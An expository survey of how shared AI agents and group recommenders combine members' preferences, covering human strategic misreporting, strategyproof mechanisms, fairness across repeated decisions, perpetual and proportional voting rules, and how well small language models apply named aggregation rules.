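Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a second paper whose title also begins *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, showed how easily a person can work out a misleading demonstration. They considered a common type of learning algorithm, which describes each demonstration by a list of features and produces behaviour that matches the average list. To get the behaviour they want, one of $N$ people should aim for a demonstration with features

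$$N \times (\text{features they want}) - (\text{sum of the others' features})$$

Mary's false temperature comes from the same formula, since $3 \times 23 - (18 + 20) = 31$. Fickinger and colleagues also proved that a computer can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so designers can't rely on the calculation being too hard.

But misleading an agent through behaviour often has a cost. If Mary plays nothing but jazz so that the kitchen speaker will choose jazz for family dinners, she has to listen to all of it. Person $i$ therefore chooses an action $x_i$ to maximise

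$$\beta\, u_i(x_i) + u_i\big(g(x_1, \dots, x_n)\big)$$

where $g$ is what the agent does after watching everyone, and $\beta$ is how much the person cares about their own action compared with the agent's. Suppose all utilities are whole numbers between 0 and $M$. Choosing a worse action costs the person at least $\beta$, and influencing the agent gains them at most $M$. If $\beta$ is greater than $M$, honesty is always best.

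Smaller penalties for lying can also deter it. Suppose three people each vote for one of three films, and the agent breaks ties at random. Adam's utilities are 0.5 for the thriller, 0.4 for the comedy and 0.1 for the documentary. John votes for the comedy and Mary for the documentary. If Adam votes honestly for the thriller, the three-way tie is worth 0.33 to him on average. If he votes for the comedy, it wins, which is worth 0.4. Lying gains him about 0.07, so a penalty larger than that would make honesty the better choice for him.

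Now suppose Adam has to watch the film he votes for, and cares about that film as much as about the group's film ($\beta = 1$). Voting for the comedy now loses him 0.1 in utility, so he should be honest. Fickinger and colleagues calculated that, of all the ways a person's utilities for three films can add up to 1, a third leave room for this kind of manipulation when voting doesn't require watching the film, but only a ninth do when $\beta = 1$. Adam would still lie if he liked the two films almost equally, because he would then lose very little by watching the comedy.

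These results are encouraging for an agent that learns from ordinary use, but the condition that guarantees honesty is hard to meet. On a scale from 0 to 10, people would have to care more than ten times as much about their demonstrations as about everything the agent later does. But a household device is more likely to learn for a few weeks and then choose music for years. People give up almost nothing to send a like or a chat message, so an agent that relies on these loses most of this protection against dishonesty.

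Whether a person gains by misleading the agent also depends on how much the group disagrees. In a simulation of two people by Fickinger and colleagues, a person did best by acting honestly when their tastes overlapped with the other person's, but not when the two wanted different things.

Honest demonstrations can still hide a good compromise. Suppose John's utilities for a thriller, a comedy and a romance are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, while Mary's are 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The comedy has the highest total utility, but neither would choose it to show the agent what they like. Fickinger and colleagues propose a procedure in which the agent carries out a person's choice only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Once John has had his thriller, he gains from his next turn only by picking another film, so over several turns he reveals his whole ranking. The procedure limits the worst-case loss of total utility,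 but the agent must act on individual requests for a while before it serves the group.

### Evidence from people who use recommenders

People adjust their behaviour to influence recommendation algorithms. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), with 750 people and a music player built for the experiment. They told some participants that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, and others that it learned from how long people listened to each song. The first group gave 11.7 likes and dislikes on average, and the second gave 6.4.

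Half of the participants had also heard that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. They gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than the rest and skipped more songs within the first few seconds. Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but Cen and colleagues argue that this can't fully explain the differences, because those expecting recommendations also made more use of the player's other buttons, which the instructions never mentioned.

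Participants then described what they did on their own apps. One had given a thumbs-up to a song during the experiment to hear similar bands, and explained, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Others ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones. About 47% of the answers described deliberate attempts to steer an algorithm. This figure is rough because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions and its results varied widely between them.

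In a survey about TikTok reported in *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023), nearly 60% of respondents said they actively curated their feeds. The paper's mathematical model shows how this can hurt people with unusual tastes. If a platform assumes that behaviour directly reflects preferences, a user with minority tastes may avoid popular content they like, for fear that the platform will mistake them for a typical user and show them only popular content.

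The same could happen in a household. Mary might enjoy the occasional thriller but never choose one, because the television already suggests plenty of them for John. The agent would conclude that she dislikes thrillers, and might reject one that all three would have enjoyed. Mary has made the agent's estimate worse, even though she hasn't tried to take anything from John.

Haupt and colleagues suggest three changes for platforms, which would also suit a shared agent:

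- Recommend minority content more often than the data alone would justify, so that people have less need to defend it.
- Tell users that some choices, such as watching something almost everyone likes, won't affect their recommendations.
- Choose the first items shown to new users so that their reactions reveal more about their tastes.

The second change works only if people believe it. It also requires the agent to discard evidence, although a film that everyone likes reveals little about how people differ.

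*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) predicts that users will mostly pick whatever they like best, and that any strategic behaviour will be relatively limited. The later experiment by Cen and colleagues is evidence against this, at least for music. But their participants were trying to improve their own recommendations, and nobody else lost anything when they succeeded.

Trying to influence what other people see is closer to the problem a shared agent faces. In a survey of 100 people in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), 32 had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to affect other people's recommendations. One wanted more people to see posts by users in need. The respondents were users of large platforms, so although the survey shows that people think about influencing others through an algorithm, it doesn't show that they would do it to get their way at home.

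### When a majority games the average

An agent that averages people's lists of weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues' system for self-driving cars does, gives a majority a particularly effective strategy. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed what happens when two groups with different preferences report their weights strategically. For simplicity, they assumed that everyone within a group has the same preferences and that every list of weights has the same overall magnitude, so nobody can gain by inflating all their weights.

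Suppose John and Mary care only about suspense and Adam cares only about humour. With suspense listed first, their weights are $(1, 0)$, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which average to $(0.67, 0.33)$. If films vary evenly in both features, Adam gets his way in about 30% of the cases where he disagrees with the other two, slightly less than his one-third share of the group. He does worse the more the two sides disagree. If their weight vectors were 150 degrees apart instead of 90, he would get his way only 16% of the time, even if everyone were honest.

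John and Mary can do better by pretending to dislike humour. If both report $(0.87, -0.5)$, the average becomes $(0.58, 0)$. Their reports cancel Adam's weight on humour, so the agent ranks films exactly as John and Mary do. Adam can't improve on this by changing his own report.

Feffer and colleagues proved that a majority can always cancel out a minority's report in this way. So whenever the two sides reach a stable pair of reports, where neither would gain by changing its own, the majority wins every disagreement. The researchers also argue informally that members of the majority don't have to conspire, as long as each knows the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average.

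Stable reports don't always exist. If two groups are close in size and want nearly opposite things, each group keeps wanting to change its report in response to the other. When the minority is one-third of the users, this happens if the two groups' lists of weights are at least 150 degrees apart. An agent that let people keep revising their preferences might then never settle.

Taking the median of each weight would remove the incentive to lie in this model, but it wouldn't help Adam. The median of the three honest lists is $(1, 0)$, so John and Mary would win every disagreement without lying. Drawing one person's weights at random would also remove the incentive to lie, and it would give Adam his way in a third of disagreements on average. Feffer and colleagues note the usual objection that this leaves too much to chance, which is more serious for the ethics of self-driving cars than for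 choosing a film.

### Remedies

Charging people for how their reports affect others can make honesty the best strategy. In one version, the Clarke tax, each person pays the amount by which their report makes the others worse off. Masthoff mentions this tax as a way for software agents to reach agreement even if some of them cheat.

Suppose each rating point is worth £1 to Ana and Ben. With honest ratings, Y wins. Without Ben's ratings, X would have won, which Ana prefers by 2 points, so Ben pays £2 for her loss. Getting Y is worth £4 to him, so he still gains £2 overall. If Ana exaggerates and X wins, she pays £4 for Ben's loss but gains only £2 from getting X, so she is better off rating honestly.

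This requires people to value the outcome in money, and a pound must be worth about the same to each of them for the choice to maximise their well-being. The money also has to leave the group. If Ana received Ben's £2, she could raise it to £3 by claiming to prefer X by 3 points. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes payments as often impractical, and few families would want to be charged for choosing dinner. Having people give up future influence instead of money might be more acceptable, but they could then manipulate the agent's record of who had lost out.

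**Strategyproof learning** tries to do without payments. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback when several people compare outputs and each wants the trained system to suit their own tastes. They found that two existing methods for learning from people with different preferences were not strategyproof. With one of these methods, a single person could make the result almost arbitrarily bad by pretending to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody. For example, if Mary's favourite films all happened to be in black and white, she could pretend to love black and white, and the others would have no reason to report an opposing preference.

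They then proved that any fully strategyproof method can also do badly, achieving at most $1/k$ of the best possible total utility in the worst case with $k$ people. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one person or choose between two fixed options. Suppose it follows Ana, who values X at 1 and Y at 0.99, while Ben and Cal value X at 0 and Y at 1. The agent picks X, for a total utility of 1, although Y would give 2.99.

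To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie and make an assumption about the available choices. Their method estimates each person's weights with a margin of error, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of informative comparisons each person provides.

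The method assumes that the agent can vary each feature independently of the others. A language model might be able to make a reply longer without making it more formal, but an agent choosing a film for a household can't offer a mixture of suspense and humour that no existing film has. The method's guarantee on total utility also includes an error that shrinks only as more people take part. In a household of three, that error can remain large however much data each person provides, so the method suits a company collecting feedback from thousands of people better than a family.

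**Showing members each other's inputs** relies on social pressure. In 2019, *User Interfaces for Counteracting Decision Manipulation in Group Recommender Systems* proposed several displays that show how group members have changed their ratings. The display that revealed the most was best at discouraging people from pushing their favourite options. If Ben can see that Ana changed her rating of Y from 4 to 0 just after he entered his, he can ask her why.

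The same information can help a manipulator, since Ana needs to know roughly what Ben reported to choose her best lie. An agent could prevent much of this manipulation by collecting everyone's first ratings privately, then revealing them all at once along with any later changes. But members who exaggerate from the start would leave no suspicious changes, and some people may not want their families to know how they rated a relative's favourite restaurant.

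### How often small groups manipulate

Nobody seems to have measured how often families or friends manipulate an agent they share. The theorems show that manipulation is possible, and the surveys and the music experiment looked at people with their own accounts. Few group recommenders have been widely used, so researchers have had little everyday behaviour to observe.

People who know each other well have some advantages in manipulating a shared agent. Mary could work out her false temperature only because she knew what John and Adam wanted, and it is easier to know what a husband wants than what a stranger wants. Such people also use the agent repeatedly, so they can learn which lies work.

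However, Ben may notice if Ana suddenly claims to hate a restaurant where she ate happily last week. And if Ana cares whether Ben enjoys his dinner, her true preferences already take his into account, so she has less to gain by lying. Fickinger and colleagues cite economic research on guilt, altruism and reciprocity that gives further reasons why people may lie less than a purely selfish person would.

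A developer could get a first estimate of how much members exaggerate by asking for private ratings twice, once before members know what the agent will use them for and again when the ratings will decide a real choice. If Ana's 6 and 4 regularly became 10 and 0 the second time, exaggeration would be a problem for the agent. If they stayed about the same, a strategyproof rule would probably do the group more harm than good.

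## Fairness over repeated decisions

A rule that is reasonable for one evening can treat someone badly over many evenings. Suppose John, Mary and Adam are flatmates who share one speaker. John and Mary like only jazz, and Adam likes only folk. Each gets a utility of 1 from an evening of the music they like and 0 from the other kind. On any single evening, jazz is a reasonable choice because it pleases two people instead of one. But over nine evenings, the additive rule chooses jazz every time, and Adam gets a total utility of 0.

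The agent can instead apply a rule to the whole period. If it plays folk on $f$ evenings, John and Mary each get a utility of $9-f$ and Adam gets $f$. The Nash rule maximises the product of the members' utilities, which here is $(9-f)^2 f$. This is 98 for two folk evenings, 108 for three and 100 for four, so the agent plays folk on three evenings.

| Rule, applied to all nine evenings | Folk evenings | John and Mary (each) | Adam | Total |
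|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
| Nash | 3 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| Least misery | 4 or 5 | 5 or 4 | 4 or 5 | 14 or 13 |

The Nash rule favors neither kind of music when applied to one evening at a time, because each kind gives somebody a utility of zero.

Inference errors can undo this. Suppose the agent has little evidence about Adam, and shrinkage has flattened its estimate of him to 0.6 for folk and 0.4 for jazz. It maximises $(9-f)^2(3.6+0.2f)$, which is 291.6 with no folk and 243.2 with one folk evening. Adam again gets no folk evenings, although the rule hasn't changed and the agent has correctly inferred which music he prefers. By its estimate, nine evenings of jazz already give him 3.6, so he doesn't appear badly off. If his two estimates always add up to 1, the one for folk has to exceed about 0.77 for him to get any folk evenings. At 0.8 he gets one, and at 0.9 he gets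 two.

The agent could set each person's zero at the option they like least. Adam's estimates would become 0.2 and 0, and the Nash rule would give folk three evenings again. But it would do the same if the estimates were 0.51 and 0.49, and three evenings are a lot for John and Mary to give up because of a guess. Asking Adam is better, and the interruption is easier to justify when one answer covers all nine evenings. If the agent doesn't ask, it may never discover its mistake, because it can't see how Adam reacts to folk without playing it.

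### Taking turns

If the flatmates choose in turn, Adam also gets three evenings out of nine. Turn-taking uses only each person's favourite, so estimates of 0.6 and 0.4 don't disadvantage him. Everyone can check that the agent is following the order, and nobody waits more than two evenings.

However, under turn-taking, each decision depends only on the preferences of the person whose turn it is. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) compared turn-taking with six other rules in simulations with 20 or 50 voters and 50 decisions. Turn-taking gave the lowest average satisfaction in every setting. Always picking the most popular option gave the highest, but in some settings the least satisfied quarter of voters got almost nothing they had approved. An agent that uses turn-taking can improve results by looking for options that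 others also like. In Masthoff's example, John rates items A, E and I equally, so on his turn the television can show E, which Adam rates 7, instead of A, which Adam rates 1.

People can also manipulate turn-taking when the group doesn't want repeats. If John knows that Mary will pick his favourite film tomorrow, he can use his own turn for his second favourite and see both.

### Satisfaction that fades and carries over

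Counting Adam's evenings treats all orders as equally good. Masthoff and Gatt, in *In Pursuit of Satisfaction and the Prevention of Embarrassment*, model satisfaction as a mood that each new item changes and that wears off. In the simplest version,

$$s_t = \delta\, s_{t-1} + x_t$$

where $s_t$ is a person's satisfaction after item $t$, $x_t$ is the effect of that item, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the share of earlier satisfaction that remains. To get $x_t$ from a rating between 1 and 10, they first adjust for how generously the person rates, then subtract the midpoint of 5.5 and square the result, keeping its sign. Before the adjustment, a 10 therefore counts nine times as much as a 7, and anything below 5.5 counts as dissatisfaction.

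Suppose a folk evening adds 1 to Adam's mood, a jazz evening subtracts 1, and half of his mood carries over to the next evening. Over nine evenings, if every third one is folk, his mood never falls below −1.5 and ends at 0.29. If the three folk evenings all come at the end, his mood falls to −1.97 but ends at 1.50. Masthoff earlier suggested that each person's satisfaction should stay above some threshold, either at the end of a sequence or, more strictly, at every moment. An agent that checks only the end would save Adam's folk evenings for last, while one that checks every evening would spread them out.

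People's memories of an experience give extra weight to how it ended. Masthoff and Gatt cite an experiment in which patients remembered a colonoscopy as less painful when it finished with an extra period of milder pain. They say they would reorder a programme to make people remember it more fondly, but wouldn't add misery to it.

They also allow for carry-over, in which a good mood improves the next item and a bad mood spoils it. Writing $m_t = \delta s_{t-1}$ for the mood left over from earlier items, their fullest version is

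$$s_t = \frac{m_t + x_t + \varepsilon\,(m_t - x_t)}{1+\delta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets how strongly the old mood colours the new item. Dividing by $1+\delta$ keeps satisfaction from growing without limit.

Testing this on television programmes is difficult because a programme can upset people who are still glad they watched it. Masthoff and Gatt instead had 22 students do three short tasks distinguishing real words from invented ones, and rate their satisfaction with their performance. Half did the hard task first and the easy one second, half did the reverse, and everyone finished with a task of medium difficulty. If satisfaction only faded, the students who did the easy task first should have been less satisfied after two tasks. They were slightly more satisfied, scoring 2.87 against 1.12 on a scale from −25 to 25. This fits carry-over, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

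The full formula matched most students' ratings closely, but this is weak support for it because the researchers chose $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ separately for each student and had only two ratings per student to match. The best values of $\delta$ ranged from 0 to 1, so one setting wouldn't suit everyone. The experiment also lasted only about 15 minutes, so it can't show whether people's annoyance about a decision lasts until the next day.

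### Recommenders that favour whoever lost out

An agent can track each member's satisfaction and give more weight to those who have been less satisfied. In *Sequential group recommendations based on satisfaction and disagreement scores*, Stratigi and colleagues (2021) tested three ways to do this. They measured satisfaction by dividing a member's predicted scores for the recommended items by the predicted scores for that member's ideal list.

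- **SDAA** mixes an item's average score with its score for whoever was least satisfied last time. The wider the gap between the most and least satisfied members, the more that one person counts.
- **SIAA** gives every member a separate weight, which rises if they have been dissatisfied overall or did much worse than someone else in the last round.
- **Average+** takes the 50 items with the highest averages, then builds a list of ten that keeps the members' satisfaction as equal as possible.

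The researchers built artificial groups of five from 20 million film ratings on MovieLens and 15 million book ratings on Goodreads. Each group got ten new items in each of 15 rounds. In some groups the members stayed the same, and in others one person left and another joined after every round. The table shows results after the last round for groups with four similar members and one who differed. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if average satisfaction is high and the gap between the most and least satisfied members is small.

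| Method | Films, same members | Films, changing members | Books, same members | Books, changing members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.594 | 0.732 | 0.510 | 0.539 |
| SDAA | 0.650 | 0.748 | 0.559 | 0.561 |
| SIAA | 0.643 | 0.760 | 0.559 | 0.593 |
| Average+ | 0.640 | 0.756 | 0.562 | 0.602 |

Keeping a record improved the score by about 0.05 in groups whose members stayed the same. Penalising disagreement about each item, without any record, did worse than the plain average. Groups with changing membership scored higher under every method, because the system never repeated an item and newcomers' favourites were still available.

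SDAA's gains were smallest when group members changed. It treats a newcomer, who has no record, as completely dissatisfied, so it gives that person the most influence possible in every round. For films, it did slightly worse than the plain average in changing groups of five dissimilar people.

Nobody in this study reported whether they were satisfied. The system calculated satisfaction from the same predictions it used to choose the items, so it couldn't detect its own mistakes. With estimates of 0.6 for folk and 0.4 for jazz, it would record Adam as 67% satisfied after every evening of jazz, though his true satisfaction is zero. *FAIRO* (2023) describes a system that adapts to several people at once and keeps running counts of how often each has been satisfied. In one test, it satisfied the occupants of three rooms about equally often, with an average of 0.64 in each. Counts like these help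 Adam only if the agent learns from him whether he was satisfied.

### Perpetual voting

Social choice theorists have studied the same problem using votes. They call it perpetual voting, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020. Each member approves some of the options in each round, and the agent chooses knowing past votes but not future ones. One aim, according to *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, is to keep people taking part by giving them good reason to expect that some decision will go their way.

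*Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (Kozachinskiy, Shen and Steifer, 2025) describes one of Lackner's rules. A person who has been satisfied $s$ times gets a weight of $1/(1+s)$, and the option with the largest total weight wins. If five of eight friends always want pizza and three always want curry, the group has pizza five times out of every eight. The table applies the rule to the flatmates, with ties going to jazz.

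| Evening | Weight for jazz | Weight for folk | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Jazz |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Jazz (tie) |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1 | Folk |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.5 | Jazz |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Jazz (tie) |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Folk |

*Perpetual Voting* (2021) studied weights based on successes and weights based on defeats, and found that few rules were proportional even when preferences never changed. Lackner and Jan Maly proved that no rule with weights based only on defeats is always proportional, although counting defeats may seem more natural than counting successes. For example, suppose a fourth flatmate moves in who likes only blues. A proportional rule would give jazz half the evenings, and folk and blues a quarter each. If everyone's weight is one plus their number of defeats, jazz gets about 60% and the others 20% each.

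Counting successes also has a flaw. Suppose the speaker plays a pop record that all three flatmates like on each of the first three evenings. Everyone now has three successes, so jazz starts with a total weight of 0.5 against 0.25 for folk, and it wins the next four evenings before their weights are equal. Without the pop record, the weights were equal after one evening of jazz. Lackner proposed that decisions everyone agrees on shouldn't affect the rest, and this rule violates that principle. An agent could fix this by leaving evenings when everyone agrees out of the record.

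Kozachinskiy and colleagues asked whether a rule can guarantee that nobody is disappointed often. When two people disagree every evening, it can't, because one of them must lose at least half the time. But they proved that it is possible when any two people rarely clash. Their rule multiplies a person's weight by a fixed factor after each disappointment, then picks the option that increases the total weight least. With two options, $N$ people, $T$ decisions and at most $C$ clashes between any pair, nobody is disappointed more than roughly

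$$T^{2/3}\,(2C\ln N)^{1/3}$$

times, up to a constant factor. Majority voting can disappoint one person every time under the same conditions. Always siding with whoever has been disappointed most does better, but can still disappoint somebody about half the time.

Those bad cases arise only when there are at least as many people as decisions, so they matter more for a large workplace channel than for a shared flat. Three flatmates form only three pairs, so if each pair clashes once a year over two options, an agent that picks something everyone approves of whenever it can will disappoint somebody on at most three evenings a year.

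### Proportional decisions

Chandak and colleagues wanted guarantees for any group whose members agree, even if nobody has identified the group in advance. Roughly, if 30% of the members can agree on an option in every round, they should get at least 30% of the decisions. If they can agree in only half the rounds, they should get 15%. They proved that three voting rules offer guarantees of this kind, and each of the three gives Adam three evenings out of nine:

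- **Sequential Phragmén** treats every decision as a cost of 1, shared among the people who approve it, and picks the option that keeps the highest individual cost lowest. On the first evening jazz costs John and Mary 0.5 each, while folk would cost Adam 1. After two evenings of jazz, John and Mary have each paid 1 and Adam nothing, so folk is next.
- **The Method of Equal Shares** gives everyone the same budget and charges a fixed price per evening. John and Mary split the price of jazz, which makes it cheaper for each of them than folk is for Adam. Jazz therefore wins until their money runs out after six evenings, and then Adam buys the last three.
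- **Proportional Approval Voting** looks at all nine evenings together. A person's first success is worth 1, the second $\tfrac12$, the third $\tfrac13$, and so on. The total is highest with six evenings of jazz and three of folk, in any order.

The order matters if Adam's mood fades or if he might move out. With the Method of Equal Shares, he would have heard no folk if he left after six evenings. Sequential Phragmén also requires no knowledge of the future, so it seems the best of the three for a household that doesn't know how many evenings it will share.

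Proportionality need not reduce total satisfaction much. On voting records from 2022 elections in 14 Colorado counties and one in California, Proportional Approval Voting gave almost the same average satisfaction as picking the most popular option on every issue, with less inequality between voters.

Chandak and colleagues also tested the rules on predicted votes, using the Moral Machine choices about self-driving cars. They trained one model for each of 197 countries and had the models vote on 100 decisions, chosen so that the countries would disagree. A single model trained on everyone's choices matched the most popular vote 84% of the time. The proportional rules spread satisfaction much more equally between countries. An agent that merges everyone into a single profile will therefore tend to side with the majority, but it can share decisions out if it keeps separate profiles.

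Some designers will still want a single fixed formula, because people can inspect it. But averaging people's lists of weights favours the majority, as Feffer and colleagues showed. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) propose averaging their directions instead. The angular mean is the direction with the smallest weighted sum of squared angles to people's individual directions. If John and Mary care only about suspense in films and Adam only about humour, the angular mean lies 30 degrees from John and Mary's direction and 60 from Adam's, and Adam gets his way in exactly a third of disagreements. His share stays at a third even if the two sides' weights are further apart, whereas ordinary averaging would reduce it.

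Baharav and colleagues proved that the angular mean gives every group at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run if the options vary evenly in all directions. On three real datasets, people's preferences were so alike that every method did well. When the researchers selected people who disagreed more, the angular mean was much more proportional than the ordinary average, and a rule that kept adjusting to past results did better still.

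The angular mean is a fixed formula, but when people want exact opposites, as with jazz and folk, it achieves this by giving weight to a feature that nobody cares about, which works much like a coin toss.

### Storable votes

Approving or rejecting an option doesn't show how much an evening matters to someone. The economist Alessandra Casella proposed storable votes in 2005 to deal with this. Each person gets one vote per decision and can save it for a later one. Adam could save his votes on the first two evenings, then cast three for folk against John and Mary's two. Repeating this would win him three evenings out of nine, and he could time them for when he most wants folk.

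But John and Mary can save votes too. On evenings when Adam casts none, John's vote alone is enough for jazz, so Mary can save hers. By the third evening the two of them could cast four votes and beat his three. To win, Adam has to be unpredictable about when he casts his votes, and even then he isn't guaranteed his share.

People may not want to budget votes for background music, so an agent could cast the votes for them. It would then have to infer which evenings matter most to each person, which is harder than inferring what they like. If shrinkage makes all evenings look equally important, the agent will cast one vote for each person every evening, and Adam will lose nine times by two votes to one.

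### When members hold different beliefs

The methods above mostly shift influence towards people who have lost out. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, proved that an agent with a Pareto-optimal plan should sometimes shift influence towards people whose predictions came true. A plan is Pareto-optimal in their sense if no other plan would be better for one person without being worse for another, with each person judging by their own beliefs.

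In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot could promise the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each would then expect $0.9 \times 30 = 27$, which is better than the 20 from half a cake. An agent that maximises a fixed-weight sum of their utilities can't give both of them an expected value of 27.

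The general result is that the agent must judge each option for a member by that member's own beliefs, and weight member $i$ by

$$w_i \times P_i(\text{what the agent has observed})$$

where $w_i$ is the starting weight and $P_i$ is the probability that the member's original beliefs gave to those observations. If everyone has the same beliefs, the weights stay in the same proportion and the formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

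Suppose John thinks it rains on 80% of weekends and Adam thinks 40%, and they start with equal weights. Each wet weekend doubles John's weight relative to Adam's, so after three in a row it is eight times as large. The same weights apply to everything the agent decides for them, so John's taste in music now also counts eight times as much as Adam's.

The argument for this arrangement is that both men would have welcomed it in advance, because each would have expected to be right. Critch and Russell hope that such arrangements will make people, companies and countries more willing to share an AI system instead of building rival ones. They mention software shared by an office team and robots shared by a family.

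The outcome can still look unfair afterwards. Being wrong about rain doesn't make Adam care less about music. Someone who knows less about the world, such as a child, could keep losing influence to adults who predict better. The bet over the cake also makes the pair worse off in total, because only one of them can be right about the colour and the winner gets 30, whereas two halves would have been worth 40 together.

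The proof assumes that the members know one another's beliefs and still disagree, and that they agree on the plan before the agent starts. Flatmates who plug in a speaker haven't agreed to bet their influence on whose beliefs are right. An agent can usually show John and Adam a weather forecast instead, and if they then agree about the weather, they have nothing left to bet on. Critch and Russell suggest research on helping members share information.

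### What to make equal

Adam's fair share depends on what the agent equalises. If each flatmate has a third of the influence, folk gets three evenings. Folk gets four or five if the agent equalises satisfaction instead, because John and Mary enjoy the same evenings.

Equalising satisfaction rewards people who are hard to please. If Adam enjoyed folk only half as much as the others enjoy jazz, the agent would have to play folk on six evenings out of nine to satisfy everyone equally. Measuring each person against their own best possible outcome, as Stratigi and colleagues do, avoids this but ignores real differences in how much people care about music.

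Counting successes raises the opposite problem. Suppose Mary now likes both jazz and folk. After four evenings of each, she has been satisfied eight times, and John and Adam four times each. Lackner's rule gives her a weight of 1/9 and each of them 1/5. If she then wants a quiet evening, she loses to either of them, although she has never decided anything. This would put her at a disadvantage for being easy-going, and she might become less so, though one could argue that her eight good evenings justify the lower weight. For low-stakes choices like music, equal influence seems the better default, since it doesn't require the agent to compare how much people enjoy things.

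### How far back the record should go

A long record can produce absurd results when the group's membership changes. Suppose John and Mary have had 90 evenings of jazz before Adam moves in. Under Lackner's rule, Adam has a weight of 1 and John and Mary have a combined weight of 2/91, so the speaker plays folk for 45 evenings in a row. Giving Adam the same record as the others is no better, because jazz then wins the next 91 evenings.

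Resetting everyone's record to zero when somebody joins restores the usual pattern of two evenings of jazz and one of folk. But it cancels what the group owes existing members, and someone who is ahead could invite a guest just to trigger a reset.

A record that fades works better. If the agent reduces everyone's count by a tenth each evening before adding the latest success, John and Mary's counts level off at about 10 however long they have lived there. When Adam arrives, he gets four evenings of folk, and then the usual pattern begins. Faster fading would shorten his initial run of folk, but it would also make the agent forget real grievances sooner. The right speed depends on the decision, so a family that takes one holiday a year needs a record lasting several years, while last month's dinner music can probably be forgotten.

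When someone is absent, the agent should record an outcome for them only if it affects them. If Adam is away for a week and John and Mary play jazz, he hasn't suffered, so the agent shouldn't make up for it with a week of folk. If an artificial delegate votes for him while he is away and folk wins, he hasn't enjoyed it either, so the agent shouldn't count it as his success. But the agent should record the choice of a shared holiday made in his absence, because it affects him after he returns.

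### Feigned disappointment

Any record of past losses gives members a reason to exaggerate them. Chandak and colleagues point out that no proportional rule of this kind can be strategyproof. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) studies one form of manipulation, in which a person falsely opposes a popular option that will win anyway and gains influence over other decisions.

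If Adam falsely says that he dislikes the pop record on the three evenings when all three flatmates enjoy it, John and Mary's votes are still enough for it to win. But Adam is credited with no successes, while they have three each, so folk beats jazz by 1 to 0.5 on the fourth evening. If he had been honest, jazz would have won on at least four evenings before folk could win.

Lackner and colleagues found that such free-riding is largely unavoidable when a rule is designed to be fair across decisions, but that it is risky for the person who tries it. If Mary does the same as Adam, only John still supports the pop record, and it may lose to something that all three like less. The risk is probably smaller among flatmates, who can often guess how the others will vote.

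An agent could check complaints against behaviour, for instance by noticing that Adam plays the pop record when he is alone. It should do so cautiously, because tastes can depend on company and people hide disappointment. Masthoff and Gatt distinguish the satisfaction people feel from the satisfaction they show, which may move towards the group's mood because they want the others to like them. An agent that discounts complaints to counter Adam's lie might also dismiss the one complaint a polite member finally makes. Asking members privately should make it easier for polite ones to complain, but it won't stop anyone from lying.

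The agent can also avoid relying on reported feelings. With storable votes, it only needs to record how many votes each person has spent. With turn-taking, it only needs to know the order, so Adam can't bring his own turn forward by anything he says about John's music.

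## How language-model agents combine preferences

A developer can write any of the rules described so far into a program, but a chat assistant built on a language model often has no such program. When John, Adam and Mary ask it for a film, it reads their messages and answers, usually without anyone having told it which rule to use.

An assistant shared by a group needs three abilities, and it can have one without the others. It has to correctly apply a rule that someone names, such as least misery, choose a sensible rule when nobody names one, and recognise when the members would want to choose the rule themselves.

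### Carrying out a named rule

Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, tested whether small language models that can run on a user's own computer correctly apply a rule for combining preferences. They simulated 1,000 groups of two, four or eight people who had rated between 5 and 50 items. Each prompt described one of four rules (additive, approval, least misery or most pleasure) in plain words, and the model had to name the winning item.

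The largest model, Phi-4, was right 83% of the time, and the two weakest were right 56% of the time. Phi-4 made almost no mistakes with up to 80 ratings, so it could probably have handled the thirty ratings in Masthoff's example. All four models became less accurate with about 100 ratings or more. Accuracy also varied by rule, averaging 82% for most pleasure and 58% for least misery. This is probably because most pleasure only requires finding the highest number, whereas least misery requires finding every item's lowest rating and then comparing them.

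The layout of the ratings made a large difference. The table shows how often Phi-4 was right when choosing among 50 items.

| Number of ratings | Listed by item | Listed by person | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% |

When the prompt lists ratings by item, the numbers the model must combine are next to each other. In a chat, people describe their tastes one person at a time, which is closer to the layout that Phi-4 handled worst. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Phi-4's accuracy across these large groups from 57% to 85%, but its accuracy with 400 ratings was still only 71%.

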